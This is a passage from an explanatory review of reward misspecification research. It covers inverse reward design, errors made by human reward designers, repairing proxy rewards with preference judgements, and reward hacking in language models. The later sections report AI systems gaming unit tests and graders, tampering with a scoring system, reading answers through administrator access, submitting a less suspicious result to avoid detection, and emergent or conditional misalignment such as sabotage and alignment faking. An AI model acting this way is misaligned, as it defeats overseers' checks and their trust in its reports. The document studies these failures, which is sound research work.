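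With β = 1, each wet day multiplies the odds in favour of the higher cost by 7.4, and each dry day divides them by 7.4. The robot therefore assigns 98 percent probability to a grass cost of 3 after six wet days and four dry ones, and to a cost of 1 after four wet days and six dry ones. Its confidence comes from the weather, and planning for the worst case offers little protection because neither candidate is right. The simulated agent of Mindermann and colleagues went wrong similarly when it assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of features.

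Giving the agent a longer list of features, including products such as grass times wetness, could let it find the right reward. But a longer list takes more evidence to narrow down, and a designer can't add a feature that nobody has thought of.

The robot can also check whether its best candidate fits the evidence well, not just better than the others. If the true penalty for grass were 3 every day, a designer with β = 1 would choose the grass route by mistake 12 percent of the time. Four or more such mistakes in ten days would happen about 2 percent of the time, so seeing that many would give the robot good reason to stop and ask. This check needs many choices, so a robot that has seen only one proxy for one yard has almost nothing to check.

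### Designers make random mistakes

Inverse reward design assumes that a designer is exponentially less likely to choose a proxy as the behaviour it produces in training gets worse. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning write rewards for a version of Singh and colleagues' grid world with food and water. The agent should spend as many steps as possible not hungry. Each participant chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

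When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the final rewards had a best policy that did as well as the intended one. When they were in opposite corners, only 47 percent did. Booth and colleagues see this as support for inverse reward design, since many of the rewards were good evidence of what the designer wanted in some layouts but did not correctly define the task. The layout changed at random each time a participant trained a new agent. A participant who trained four agents had about a one in five chance of never seeing food and water in opposite corners, so some of the failures may have been in layouts the designer hadn't seen.

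But the mistakes were systematic. In describing their reasoning, 83 percent of participants ranked the states by how good each seemed at that moment, whereas an agent adds up rewards over time. Only 30 percent mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step, even though the ranking looks sensible.

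The usual designer model handles such a mistake badly. In one of Booth and colleagues' computer experiments, an agent with a good reward avoided hunger for an average of 46 steps out of 200, while an agent that only drinks avoids hunger for none. If β is 1 per step, a proxy that leads to endless drinking is about 10²⁰ times less likely than the good reward, so an agent given that proxy will conclude that the designer wants it to drink. Lowering β to 0.01 makes the bad proxy 63 percent as likely as the good reward, but then the agent learns almost nothing from either.

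A better designer model might treat the four numbers as a ranking of states, which would show that this participant most wanted the agent to be neither hungry nor thirsty. The ranking would still contain an error, because the participant ranked being thirsty below being hungry, although thirst matters only because it stops the agent from eating. Booth and colleagues suggest that researchers study such systematic errors and build them into the inference.

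They also found that designers fit their rewards to a particular learner. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one of these algorithms, a reward that one participant abandoned led to about 28 steps without hunger per episode, compared with 0.2 for the one they submitted. In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07. To interpret such a reward, an agent would have to simulate the designer's learner, including its settings.

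Ninety-seven percent of the participants added shaping rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from a reward of 1 for not being hungry. This makes the two-switch problem more realistic than it first appears, because people often reward the outcome and also the steps they expect the agent to take.

This evidence comes from one small grid world and sessions of about an hour, but a later study suggests that lack of time doesn't fully explain the difficulty. Muslimani and colleagues asked eleven practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for the same task. Without the agreement score described earlier, they picked the better reward 65 percent of the time, and 55 percent of them did no better than chance. Six spent longer without the score than with it and still chose worse. The score helped, but it relied on "expert" preferences that came from the task's own measure of success,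 so a real expert's preferences would probably help less. Three practitioners chose perfectly even without the score, so a single value of β won't fit everyone.

Another approach is to prevent designers' mistakes instead of modelling them. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) guides a designer from a task description to measurable outcomes, and then to reward terms based on those outcomes rather than on intermediate behaviour. Preference questions narrow down the weights on these terms. The method could discourage designers from rewarding particular steps, but it still assumes that a weighted sum can express what they want.

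When a language model writes the reward, its mistakes may follow a different pattern. Many of the systems in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* keep whichever reward leads to the highest benchmark score. This selects for errors that raise the score, so the errors are not random either. The paper predicts that stronger systems will widen the gap between high scores and natural behaviour unless designers include naturalness in the objective or the feedback.

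### The agent knows how the person chooses

A person who knows that a robot is learning from them may try to teach it, instead of just doing the task well. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call such a person "pedagogic" and call someone who simply pursues the objective "literal". They ask what happens if the robot misjudges which kind of person it is learning from.

Suppose a robot doesn't know whether it may walk on grass, and it sees a person take a route over pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, but a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement. A robot that starts from even odds therefore concludes that grass is forbidden with probability two thirds if it assumes the person is literal, and with certainty if it assumes the person is teaching.

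If the person was teaching, the first robot's conclusion is too weak but points in the right direction. If the person was literal and grass is allowed, the second robot is wrongly certain that it must avoid the grass, and it will take any detour, however long, to do so.

Milli and Dragan prove that the second mistake is never the cheaper one. Let U be the payoff that the person and robot share, such as the accuracy of the robot's conclusion. The proof has three steps:

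1. U(teacher, robot expecting a teacher) ≥ U(teacher, robot expecting a literal person), because the first robot responds as well as possible to a teacher.
2. U(teacher, robot expecting a literal person) ≥ U(literal person, same robot), because teaching is meant to help this robot and by assumption does no harm.
3. U(literal person, robot expecting a literal person) ≥ U(literal person, robot expecting a teacher), because the first robot responds as well as possible to a literal person.

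The last two steps together imply that a robot that takes a teacher literally does at least as well as one that mistakes a literal person for a teacher. This holds for any task in which the person and the robot share a payoff, provided that people who try to teach are actually helpful.

Milli and Dragan tested this on demonstrations that 60 people had given in an earlier study. Each person moved through a grid with tiles of three colours, any of which could be safe or carry a penalty of 2 points. Some participants earned points only for their own route. The others also earned whatever another person scored after learning from their demonstration. As the proof predicts, a robot that expected a teacher but got a literal person drew worse conclusions than one that expected a literal person but got a teacher. More surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that expected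 literal people did slightly better than the one that expected teachers, although that difference was not statistically significant.

Part of the reason is that people vary. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70 percent of the participants who had a reason to teach. In simulations with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected a teacher fell to 90 percent, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. But the first robot would still have been more accurate, so people must also differ from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

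A model that predicts people better won't necessarily fix this. Suppose a robot sees nine runs, three from people with aim A and six from people with aim B, and a third of the runs in each group follow the same ambiguous path. An accurate model gives that path the same probability under both aims, so a robot with an even prior stays at 50 percent when it sees the path. A worse model, which wrongly predicts that people with aim B take the path two thirds of the time, moves the robot to 67 percent for B. That is the right direction in two of the three ambiguous runs. The worse model helps because its error offsets the error in the even prior, since B is twice as common as A. Improving one part of a model of people can therefore make the robot's conclusions worse if other parts are still wrong.

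These results favour the assumption in inverse reward design that the designer wrote the proxy for an agent that would simply maximise it rather than interpret it. However, designers may write rewards differently once they know that an agent will interpret them, for example by exaggerating a penalty for emphasis.

People's demonstrations can also change with how a robot asks for them. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), 12 participants gave demonstrations to a robot arm under three conditions: with no guidance, after seeing the robot perform the task, or after a targeted explanation. In one task, the standard deviation of the feature that the reward had left unclear was 0.022 without guidance, 0.031 after seeing the robot perform and 0.099 after an explanation. The study treats this wider spread as a limitation. An agent that assumed equal noise in every condition would give some demonstrations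 too much weight and others too little.

### Different sources agree

A person may say they want avocado toast but nearly always eat cake. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, use this example to ask what an agent should believe when its sources of reward information conflict. The person may have said it only to impress friends, or they may want to eat better but give in to temptation. The agent can tell that at least one of its models of the person is confidently wrong, but not which source is misleading.

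The usual Bayesian method multiplies the likelihoods from the two sources. With some illustrative numbers and even prior odds, this happens:

| What the person wants | Likelihood from their words | Likelihood from their past meals | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.95 | 0.001 | 22% |
| Cake | 0.001 | 0.95 | 22% |
| Pasta | 0.05 | 0.05 | 57% |

The agent concludes that the person probably wants pasta, which neither source supports. If the likelihood of cake from the person's words were 0.01 instead of 0.001, cake would have a posterior probability of 73 percent. The answer depends on the exact probabilities each model assigns to unlikely events, and models of people are least reliable for those events.

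Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the agent to become less certain when its sources conflict. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, starts from two reward functions and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a random proportion between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of runs, using that proportion as the chance that each run comes from an agent following the first reward rather than the second.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward that would produce this mixture of behaviour.

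Each repetition gives one sample from the agent's new distribution over rewards. Every sampled reward leads to average behaviour between those of the two original rewards, so none leads to a lower true return than the worse of the two. This guarantee gives little protection if both original rewards lead the agent into lava.

The researchers list four properties that a combined distribution should have, and compare the method with a variant that lets the agent take each feature's weight from either source separately:

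| Desired property | Original method | Separate-weights variant |
|---|---|---|
| Includes every reward that takes each weight from one source or the other | No | Yes |
| Includes all the trade-offs between those of the two sources | No | Yes |
| Keeps behaviour that the sources agree on | Yes, feature by feature | Only if every combination of their weights leads to the same behaviour |
| Gives the behaviours favoured by each source about equal weight | Yes | Yes |

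They illustrate the second property with four flights: one costs $1 and takes 9 hours, one costs $2 and takes 5, one costs $6 and takes 2, and one costs $9 and takes 1. One source suggests that the traveller wants the shortest flight, and the other suggests the cheapest. An agent that considers only those two extremes will never offer the $2 or $6 flight, although the traveller may well prefer one of them.

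No method had all four properties in full, because the first and third can require opposite actions. In a simulated kitchen, a robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast. None of these steps can be undone. One source gives cake a weight of 3 and toast 0, the other reverses these weights, and both give pasta 1. The robot's planner avoids actions that would make a plausible reward unattainable.

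With the original method, the robot makes dough, which is useful progress because both sources favour a food made from dough. But both sources could be wrong about the food they favour, in which case the true weights are 0 for cake, 0 for toast and 1 for pasta. The original method leaves this reward off its list, and making dough has used up the flour. The separate-weights variant includes this reward, so the robot keeps the flour and makes nothing.

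The original method can also be too cautious. In another test, one source rewarded only toast and the other only cake, with a smaller weight. Adding the two rewards always led the robot to make toast. Both versions of the new method were better at keeping both options open, but they sometimes led the robot to do nothing, because inverse reinforcement learning had assigned a negative reward to dough.

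Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend the original method when the robot has to act on what it knows, and the variant when including the true reward matters more. The variant makes most sense for a robot that can ask what to cook before it uses the flour, but they did not test either method with a robot that asks a person questions.

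## Repairing a proxy with preference judgements

A designer whose proxy misleads an agent doesn't have to throw it away. They can keep the written reward and use people's judgements to learn only a correction, g:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g

The correction, g, is usually a neural network that adds a positive or negative amount to the proxy reward at each step. Some choice of g would turn the proxy into exactly the true reward. The program learns g from preference judgements on pairs of trajectories.

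Repairing a proxy may take fewer judgements than learning a reward from nothing, because the proxy may already contain most of the information the agent needs. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, Logan Mondal Bhamidipaty and Emma Brunskill trained an agent to water tomatoes in a grid world using judgements alone. The true reward counts each tomato once, when the agent first reaches it. After 1,800 judgements, the agent had learned only that being at a tomato is good, so it went to one tomato and stayed there. The hand-written proxy for this task already includes the first-visit rule. Its one error is a bonus for standing in the sprinkler, so g only has to cancel that bonus.

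The saving depends on the correction g being simpler than the true reward. If the proxy is wrong nearly everywhere, g is about as hard to learn as the true reward.

### Preference-Based Reward Repair

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call their method Preference-Based Reward Repair. It needs a reference policy, which can be a poor one, and it repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward. In the first round g is zero, so this is the original proxy.
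2. Run the trained policy k times and the reference policy k times.
3. Ask for a judgement on every pair made up of one trajectory from each policy, which gives k² judgements.
4. Fit g again, using all the judgements so far.

The trained policy exposes whatever the current reward overrates, and the reference policy gives the judge something different to compare it with.

To fit g, the program first sorts the pairs by whether the original proxy ranks them as the judge did. It then minimises a loss with three terms:

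loss = preference loss + λ₁ × (penalty on correctly ranked pairs) + λ₂ × (penalty on misranked pairs)

The preference loss is the usual one for reward models, which shrinks as the judge's choices become more probable under the repaired reward.

The penalty on correctly ranked pairs is the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)², where g(τ) is the total correction along a trajectory. It discourages changing the proxy reward where it already seems correct.

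The penalty on misranked pairs is the average of g(τ)² for the preferred trajectory only. The program can correct the other trajectory without penalty, so it tends to fix a wrong ranking by lowering that trajectory's reward rather than raising the preferred one's.

The yard with lava shows why this helps. The proxy gives the lava route 10, the grass route 2 and the dirt route 4, and the true returns are −90, 2 and 4. The trained robot crosses the lava, the reference policy crosses the grass, and the judge prefers the grass. There are many ways to make the repaired reward agree:

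| Correction | Lava | Grass | Dirt | Penalty on the preferred trajectory | Route the robot takes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0 | Lava |
| Raise grass by 12 | 10 | 14 | 4 | 144 | Grass |
| Raise grass by 6, lower lava by 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 36 | Grass |
| Lower lava by 12 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | Dirt |

Each of the three corrections puts grass ahead of lava by 4, so the Bradley–Terry probability of the judge's choice is 98 percent and the preference loss is the same for all three. But the robot copies the reference policy if the correction raises the reward for grass, whereas if it lowers the reward for lava, the robot takes the next most promising route, which here is the best one. In the next round the judge prefers dirt to grass. The proxy already ranks them that way, and the penalty on correctly ranked pairs keeps g close to zero on both.

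The robot can't learn how bad the lava is from one judgement. A correction of −12 over five cells is a penalty of 2.4 per cell, compared with a true penalty of 20, so the repaired robot would still cross one cell of lava to avoid six cells of dirt. More judgements of the same kind would make the correction larger, but only slowly, because the preference loss is already close to zero.

The loss suits proxies that are too generous. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think most known cases of reward hacking involve this kind of error, which they compare to the harmful errors that Shang and colleagues identified. When a proxy is too harsh, the penalties hinder its repair. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues limit this by setting both weights to 10 divided by the number of correctly ranked pairs, so the penalties shrink as judgements accumulate.

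They also give a small example in which the method gets stuck. In the yard, the equivalent would be a gravel path with a true return of 8 that the proxy scores at 3. The robot settles on dirt, which the proxy correctly ranks above the reference policy's grass. Nobody ever compares gravel with dirt, so the robot never finds the better path. In another constructed example, with n possible actions, the method needs one judgement to find the best action, while comparing random pairs needs n/2 judgements on average before it makes a useful correction.

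### Tests on four simulated tasks

The researchers used the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato simulations from earlier work on reward hacking, but made the layout of the tomato simulation harder.

| Task | Reference policy | Steps per run | Judgements per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Imitates real lockdown policies | 192 | 6,241 |
| Glucose | Imitates a few runs of a standard insulin controller | 5,760 | 1,521 |
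| Traffic | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving | 300 | 361 |
| Tomatoes | Goes to only some of the tomatoes | 100 | 361 |

A program rather than people made every judgement, drawing it from the noisily rational formula using the true reward. The researchers say that collecting so many judgements from experts would have cost too much. At 30 seconds per judgement, one round of the pandemic task would take 52 hours. Repairing the proxy took fewer judgements than the rival methods needed, but still a large number.

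The rivals were:

- learning a reward from nothing, with judgements on the pairs about which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most
- the same idea with a penalty for straying from the reference policy
- residual reward models, a different way of learning a correction, with and without such a penalty
- constrained optimisation, which keeps the original proxy, adds a penalty and uses no judgements

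After two rounds, repair had a clearly higher true return than every other method on three of the four tasks. In traffic, it only tied with learning a reward from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat every other method on all four tasks and did better than its own reference policy on each. Its return was also steadier on three of them. The other methods' returns often fell after a new batch of judgements, which is a serious problem because a designer who can't measure the true reward can't tell which round to keep.

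These results came from three runs with different random seeds. The researchers later ran six more for repair and the four rival methods that learn from judgements, and averaged the middle five of the nine. Repair was significantly better than each of these rivals in at least one round, except in traffic, and no rival was significantly better than repair in any round after the judgements began. To help choose the learning rates and network sizes, both for repair and for learning from nothing, the researchers used trajectories from a policy trained on the true reward, which a designer couldn't do.

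Repair did better than constrained optimisation, even though the researchers, following *Correlated Proxies*, gave constrained optimisation the kind and strength of penalty that worked best according to the true reward. But they were interested in cases where the reference policy is too poor for staying near it to give good results. Constrained optimisation also needs no preference judgements, so a designer with a good reference policy and no judges might still prefer it.

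Both parts of the method seem to matter. When the researchers kept the comparisons with the reference policy but used only the ordinary preference loss, returns were lower and less stable on every task. In the tomato world, the correction raised the reward for the three tomatoes that the reference policy visited, and the agent ignored the others. Rival repair methods given the new loss still needed more judgements than Preference-Based Reward Repair, except in traffic. The case for both penalties is weaker, since dropping just one did harm only in the pandemic and glucose tasks.

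A randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as the original ones. The researchers conclude that the reference policy needs to visit usefully different states but does not need to perform well. A random proxy did not work. In the tomato world, repair starting from an untrained network never came close to the best return, and the researchers suggest learning a reward from scratch in such cases. Proxies that were too harsh did better. One that penalised some of the tomatoes led to a nearly optimal policy, though it took more judgements.

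In the tomato world, the method tolerated slightly noisier judgements but did worse when the researchers halved β, the reliability of the simulated judge. Halving β means that a judge who would have got a comparison right 90 percent of the time gets it right only 75 percent of the time.

The researchers also trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than during the repair. Longer training maintained or improved the true return in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually lowered it in the glucose task. The repair had corrected the reward only for behaviour that shorter training runs produced, so it was still a proxy that a stronger optimiser could exploit. The researchers advise training a new policy for about as many steps as in each round of repair.

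### The two guarantees

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a bound on regret for a variant of the method that they did not use in these tests. The bound assumes that a trajectory's true return is a weighted sum of known features and that judges follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Under these assumptions, total regret over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average per round halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The variant keeps a list of policies that could still be the best and works out which two would be most informative to compare. It compares the trained policy with the reference policy only if that would be nearly as informative. Finding the most informative pair is intractable for the four simulated tasks, so the tested version always compares the trained policy with the reference.

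The tested version couldn't satisfy such a bound for long anyway. The bound applies to the average regret of the two policies in each comparison, summed over all rounds. An imperfect reference policy adds at least a fixed amount of regret in every round, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

Even for the variant, the bound doesn't explain why repairing the proxy should save judgements, because it is the same whether the proxy is good or bad and is no better than the bound for an earlier algorithm without a proxy. The researchers tested the variant on three random worlds with six states each, and total regret grew more slowly than √T. To get this result, they had to shrink the theorem's margin for uncertainty drastically, because with the full margin the algorithm never ruled out any policy.

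A separate theorem does apply to the tested algorithm, under strong assumptions. Define the regret of a trajectory as the true reward that its choices gave up compared with the best choices available, leaving out luck. The theorem assumes that judges always prefer the trajectory with less regret, that they compare every trajectory the two policies can produce, that the repaired reward fits all their judgements and that training finds the best policy for it. If the trained policy is then the same as in the previous round, it does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof is short:

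1. Since the policy hasn't changed, judges have already compared its trajectories with the reference policy's, and the repaired reward agrees with them.
2. The policy is the best one for the repaired reward, so by that reward its trajectories have no regret. Each is at least as good as any reference trajectory.
3. The judges see the same order, so the same is true by the true reward.
4. Averaging over trajectories, the policy's true return is at least as high as the reference policy's.

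The theorem doesn't imply that the policy will ever stop changing. The simulated judgements also didn't meet the theorem's conditions, because they were noisy and depended on total reward rather than regret. If the reference policy is random, the theorem guarantees only that the agent does no worse than a random policy.

### Residual reward models

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, arrived at the same sum at about the same time. They fit the correction with the ordinary preference loss, and the network also receives the proxy's value as an input. They derive the method by assuming that the true reward equals the proxy plus an error that follows a normal distribution. The most probable correction is then the one that minimises

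preference loss + (correction)²

up to a constant weight. This treats the proxy as evidence, with a very simple designer model in which large mistakes are less likely than small ones.

In practice, they rescale the proxy to have a standard deviation of 1, then replace the squared term with a cap that keeps the correction between −1 and 1 at each step. The correction can therefore reverse the ranking of two steps only if their proxy rewards differ by less than two standard deviations. This range is enough to correct a proxy that is roughly right, but it might not be enough for one that gives an enormous bonus to a single mistake.

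The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, such as pressing a button and opening a door, with simulated judgements and ten seeds. The proxies were simple distances written by hand, reward code from GPT-5, or rewards learned from demonstrations. With all three, the robots learned faster than with PEBBLE, a standard method that learns a reward from judgements alone. In a separate test on two tasks, robots trained only on a proxy succeeded at most 60 percent of the time, but with the correction they reached 100 percent. On the button task, the robot stalled at 20 percent success when the researchers took a reward network learned from demonstrations and retrained it on judgements, but reached 100 percent when they kept the network fixed and learned a correction.

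The proxy also made learning less sensitive to wrong judgements. These are the success rates on the button task:

| Starting point | 10% of judgements wrong | 15% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No proxy | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Reward from demonstrations | 46.5% | 28.8% |
| Reward code from GPT-5 | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Hand-written distance | 98.8% | 46.0% |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that this method did poorly in the tomato world, and they attributed this to the choice of comparisons. An agent trained on the proxy heads straight for the sprinkler. The residual method compares the agent's own trajectories with one another, and the better ones pass a few more tomatoes on the way there. The correction therefore raises the reward around that path and keeps the agent in the same corner of the grid. Comparing the agent with a policy that goes somewhere else prevents this.

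They suspect that Cao and colleagues did well because their proxies already led the robots toward the goal. This can't be the whole explanation, since Cao and colleagues also reached 100 percent success with a proxy whose sign was reversed. The network learned that low proxy values went with preferred behaviour. Perhaps their robots could find useful behaviour under almost any reward, which is much less likely in a task where one mistake earns a large reward forever.

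### Reshaping scores without new judgements

For language models, a cheaper option is to keep the reward model's ranking and change only the scale of its scores. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe this as calibration, and it makes sense only if the proxy is already nearly right. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt and put the difference through an S-shaped curve:

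new reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score − reference score)))

This is the Bradley–Terry probability, under the reward model, that the new answer is better than the reference answer. If the reference answer scores 0, answers that score 1, 3 and 10 get new rewards of 0.73, 0.95 and almost exactly 1. Raising the score from 1 to 3 adds 0.22 to the new reward, but raising it from 3 to 10 adds less than 0.05, so training does little to push the language model towards the extreme scores that often turn out to be errors. The new reward rises fastest where the two scores are equal, which is roughly where training starts.

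Fu and colleagues trained versions of Gemma2-2B, a small language model, on either raw or reshaped scores, and another model compared each version's answers with those from before this training. With an adjustment for length, the version trained on raw scores won 0.1 percent of comparisons and the one trained on reshaped scores won 70.8 percent. Just rescaling the scores by the lowest and highest seen so far gave a win rate of 67.0 percent, so much of the benefit may come from keeping rewards within a fixed range. The KL penalty in these runs was very weak, and a stronger one improved the results from raw scores in a separate test.

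Reshaping doesn't raise peak quality by much. Fu and colleagues see its main advantage as keeping quality high for longer, so the exact moment training stops matters less. One of their four language models, Qwen3-4B, didn't collapse with either kind of score.

The formula never changes which of two answers to a prompt scores higher. It would still rank lava above dirt in the yard. Fixing a misranked pair therefore takes a correction like g and someone to judge which of the two is better.

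### Who does the judging

Cao and colleagues tested their method with five volunteers, who made 400 judgements between them while a simulated robot learned to open a window. The robot learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE. The interface displayed each clip's total reward as a rough guide. If this was the true reward, the volunteers had help that a designer couldn't normally give them. Cao and colleagues also ran policies on a real robot arm, where the version with a proxy picked up a block and moved it to a target in 95 percent of attempts, compared with none for PEBBLE. A program made the judgements in that test, so the result is evidence about transfer from simulation to a real robot, not about human judges.

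*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) adds a learned correction to reward code written by a language model, and replaces human judges with a vision-language model that compares videos. It keeps the draft of the code that agrees with the most judgements, because choosing by task success can favour a reward for driving in a nail by any means, including hitting it with the hammer's handle. The vision-language model also rates how important each frame is, which helps the correction assign credit within a clip. The combined reward outperformed earlier automated methods on ten simulated tasks and five real ones. In simulation, however, the researchers hid the robot arm in the images that the correction learns from, so the correction can't penalise awkward arm movements.

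Researchers are making similar repairs to reward models for language models. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) addresses reward models that reverse their ranking of two answers when the text is reworded without changing its meaning. One of its two remedies adds a component that learns to adjust the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) addresses reward hacking in open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer.

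Tests with human judges are still fairly rare. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of algorithms from 2012 to 2024 that learn rewards from preferences. The review found that researchers had tested fewer than half of them on people other than the authors. The paper's own study had eight participants, who rated single clips instead of comparing pairs. They used the rating scale very unevenly, and some gave certain ratings to only one clip.

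People also can't answer as many questions as a program can. The volunteers who worked with Cao and colleagues made 400 judgements, while the simulated judge in the same study made 5,000 over a full run of the standard robot-arm tasks. Preference-Based Reward Repair used 361 judgements even in its smallest rounds. Those 361 judgements cover only 38 trajectories, so a person might be able to rank them with less effort than judging every pair. Nobody has tried Preference-Based Reward Repair with human judges.

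## What language models learn from rewards that can be gamed

Reward models and automatic checks are both proxies, and a language model can satisfy either without doing the task. Reward models often favour longer answers, so a language model can raise its score by padding. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* describes this length bias as a common way of exploiting a reward model. Unit tests are just as easy to game when there are few of them. If a task asks for a function that finds the largest number in a list, and the only test expects 9 for the list 3, 9, 4, then a function that always returns 9 will pass.

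Checks on mathematical answers have gaps too. As Shang and colleagues point out, they usually ignore the intermediate steps, so a wrong derivation that reaches the right number earns the full reward. They can also parse a correct answer incorrectly and give it no reward.

Developers can correct some of these errors during training. They also need to know what a model learns from the errors they miss, because a model that learns to cheat on tests may also behave worse in unrelated situations.

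### Retraining the reward model

A reward model's scores become less reliable as training changes what the language model writes. Many developers therefore repeat a cycle of collecting judgements on the current model's answers, retraining the reward model and training the language model again.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested four such rounds. In each round, a language model with 410 million parameters wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters, standing in for people, chose the better answer. The researchers trained a reward model with 70 million parameters on these choices, then trained the language model against it for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They ran nearly every version with eight random seeds and used the large reward model to measure true reward on 2,000 new instructions.

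After one round, the true reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, falling below zero. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergences. The best version trained each new reward model on the judgements from all the rounds so far. Using only the latest 1,000 judgements, or 1,000 sampled from all rounds, worked less well, probably partly because there was less data. But the version with only the latest judgements still did much better than the first round with no more data, so it also matters which answers the judge sees.

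The researchers also tried combining the reward models from different rounds. Averaging the scores of the small reward models worked no better than using the latest one alone. By the fourth round, averaging the scores of reward models with 160 million parameters, or taking the lowest score, worked nearly as well as pooling the judgements.

Most methods gained little after the third round, and all of them still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth. Policies that had already over-optimised were hard to correct. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Starting each round from a policy partway between the previous round's first and last policies steadily improved the average, but did not fix the worst runs. Restarting from the original language model was therefore the most robust choice.

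The results may look better with the simulated judge than they would with people, because the same model supplied the judgements and measured success. If human judges prefer padded answers, collecting more of their judgements won't remove the length bias.

### Finding faulty graders

Collecting new judgements doesn't repair a weak unit test. Someone has to notice the weakness, and one way is to run the model's programs on tests the model hasn't seen. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) measured reward hacking this way in *Inoculation Prompting*, counting a program as a hack if it passed the test in the prompt but failed the hidden ones. A developer could make the same comparison for each training task and rewrite the tests for tasks with many hacks. The hidden tests are still a proxy, though, and they don't help if a model tampers with the grading program itself.

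*Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists two cases of such tampering, in which the model altered a scoring system so that it always returned a perfect score. In two others, the model reasoned about whether unfair methods were ethical and then used them, such as reading the correct answers with administrator access. In a fifth, it got a near-perfect result by obvious cheating but submitted a less suspicious one, and it mentioned avoiding detection in its reasoning. These cases came from tests of dangerous capabilities rather than training, but they suggest that developers who look for faulty graders by searching for implausibly high scores will miss some of them.

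Developers also change how they grade models during training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes alignment improvements ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to grading during reinforcement learning. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, readers can't tell from the finished model's improvement how much the changes to grading helped.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

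In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and several groups have since asked whether learning to exploit a reward has the same effect.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) tested this with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In the examples, an assistant exploited the way its work would be scored, often on tasks unrelated to computers. The trained models also exploited scoring rules on new tasks, and some became misaligned in other ways. Another paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), reproduced the wider misalignment. Training on very similar examples without the exploits did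 not cause it, so the exploits seem to have been responsible. However, these models copied exploits from examples rather than discovering them through reward.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaves in other ways. The researchers first taught a model about several ways to cheat, either by describing them in the prompt or by training it on synthetic documents about them. One was to make the program exit with the code that signals success before any test could fail. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training where these tricks worked. After the model learned to cheat, it became more misaligned on all of their tests for other misconduct, such as sabotage, cooperation with malicious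 people and faking agreement with its training.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that later safety training, using human preferences about chat-like prompts, reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests. But up to 70 percent of the original misalignment remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

Attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result with open models have had mixed results. The models reliably learned to exploit coding tasks, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent in one set of experiments and almost absent in another. In some models, the synthetic documents raised misalignment scores before any reinforcement learning, so the reward can't have been the only cause in those models. The second set of experiments used more varied exploits and no synthetic documents. Its models may have learned a collection of tricks rather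 than a general tendency to misbehave. It is still unclear which features of Anthropic's training matter most.

Dubiński and colleagues use the term "conditional misalignment" for misbehaviour that appears only when the prompt resembles the training data. They tested for it by asking general questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without a cue from training. In the first two rows of the table, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. In the third, it was wording about preparing materials for a class.

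| Training | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 ordinary chats | Near zero | 0.4% |
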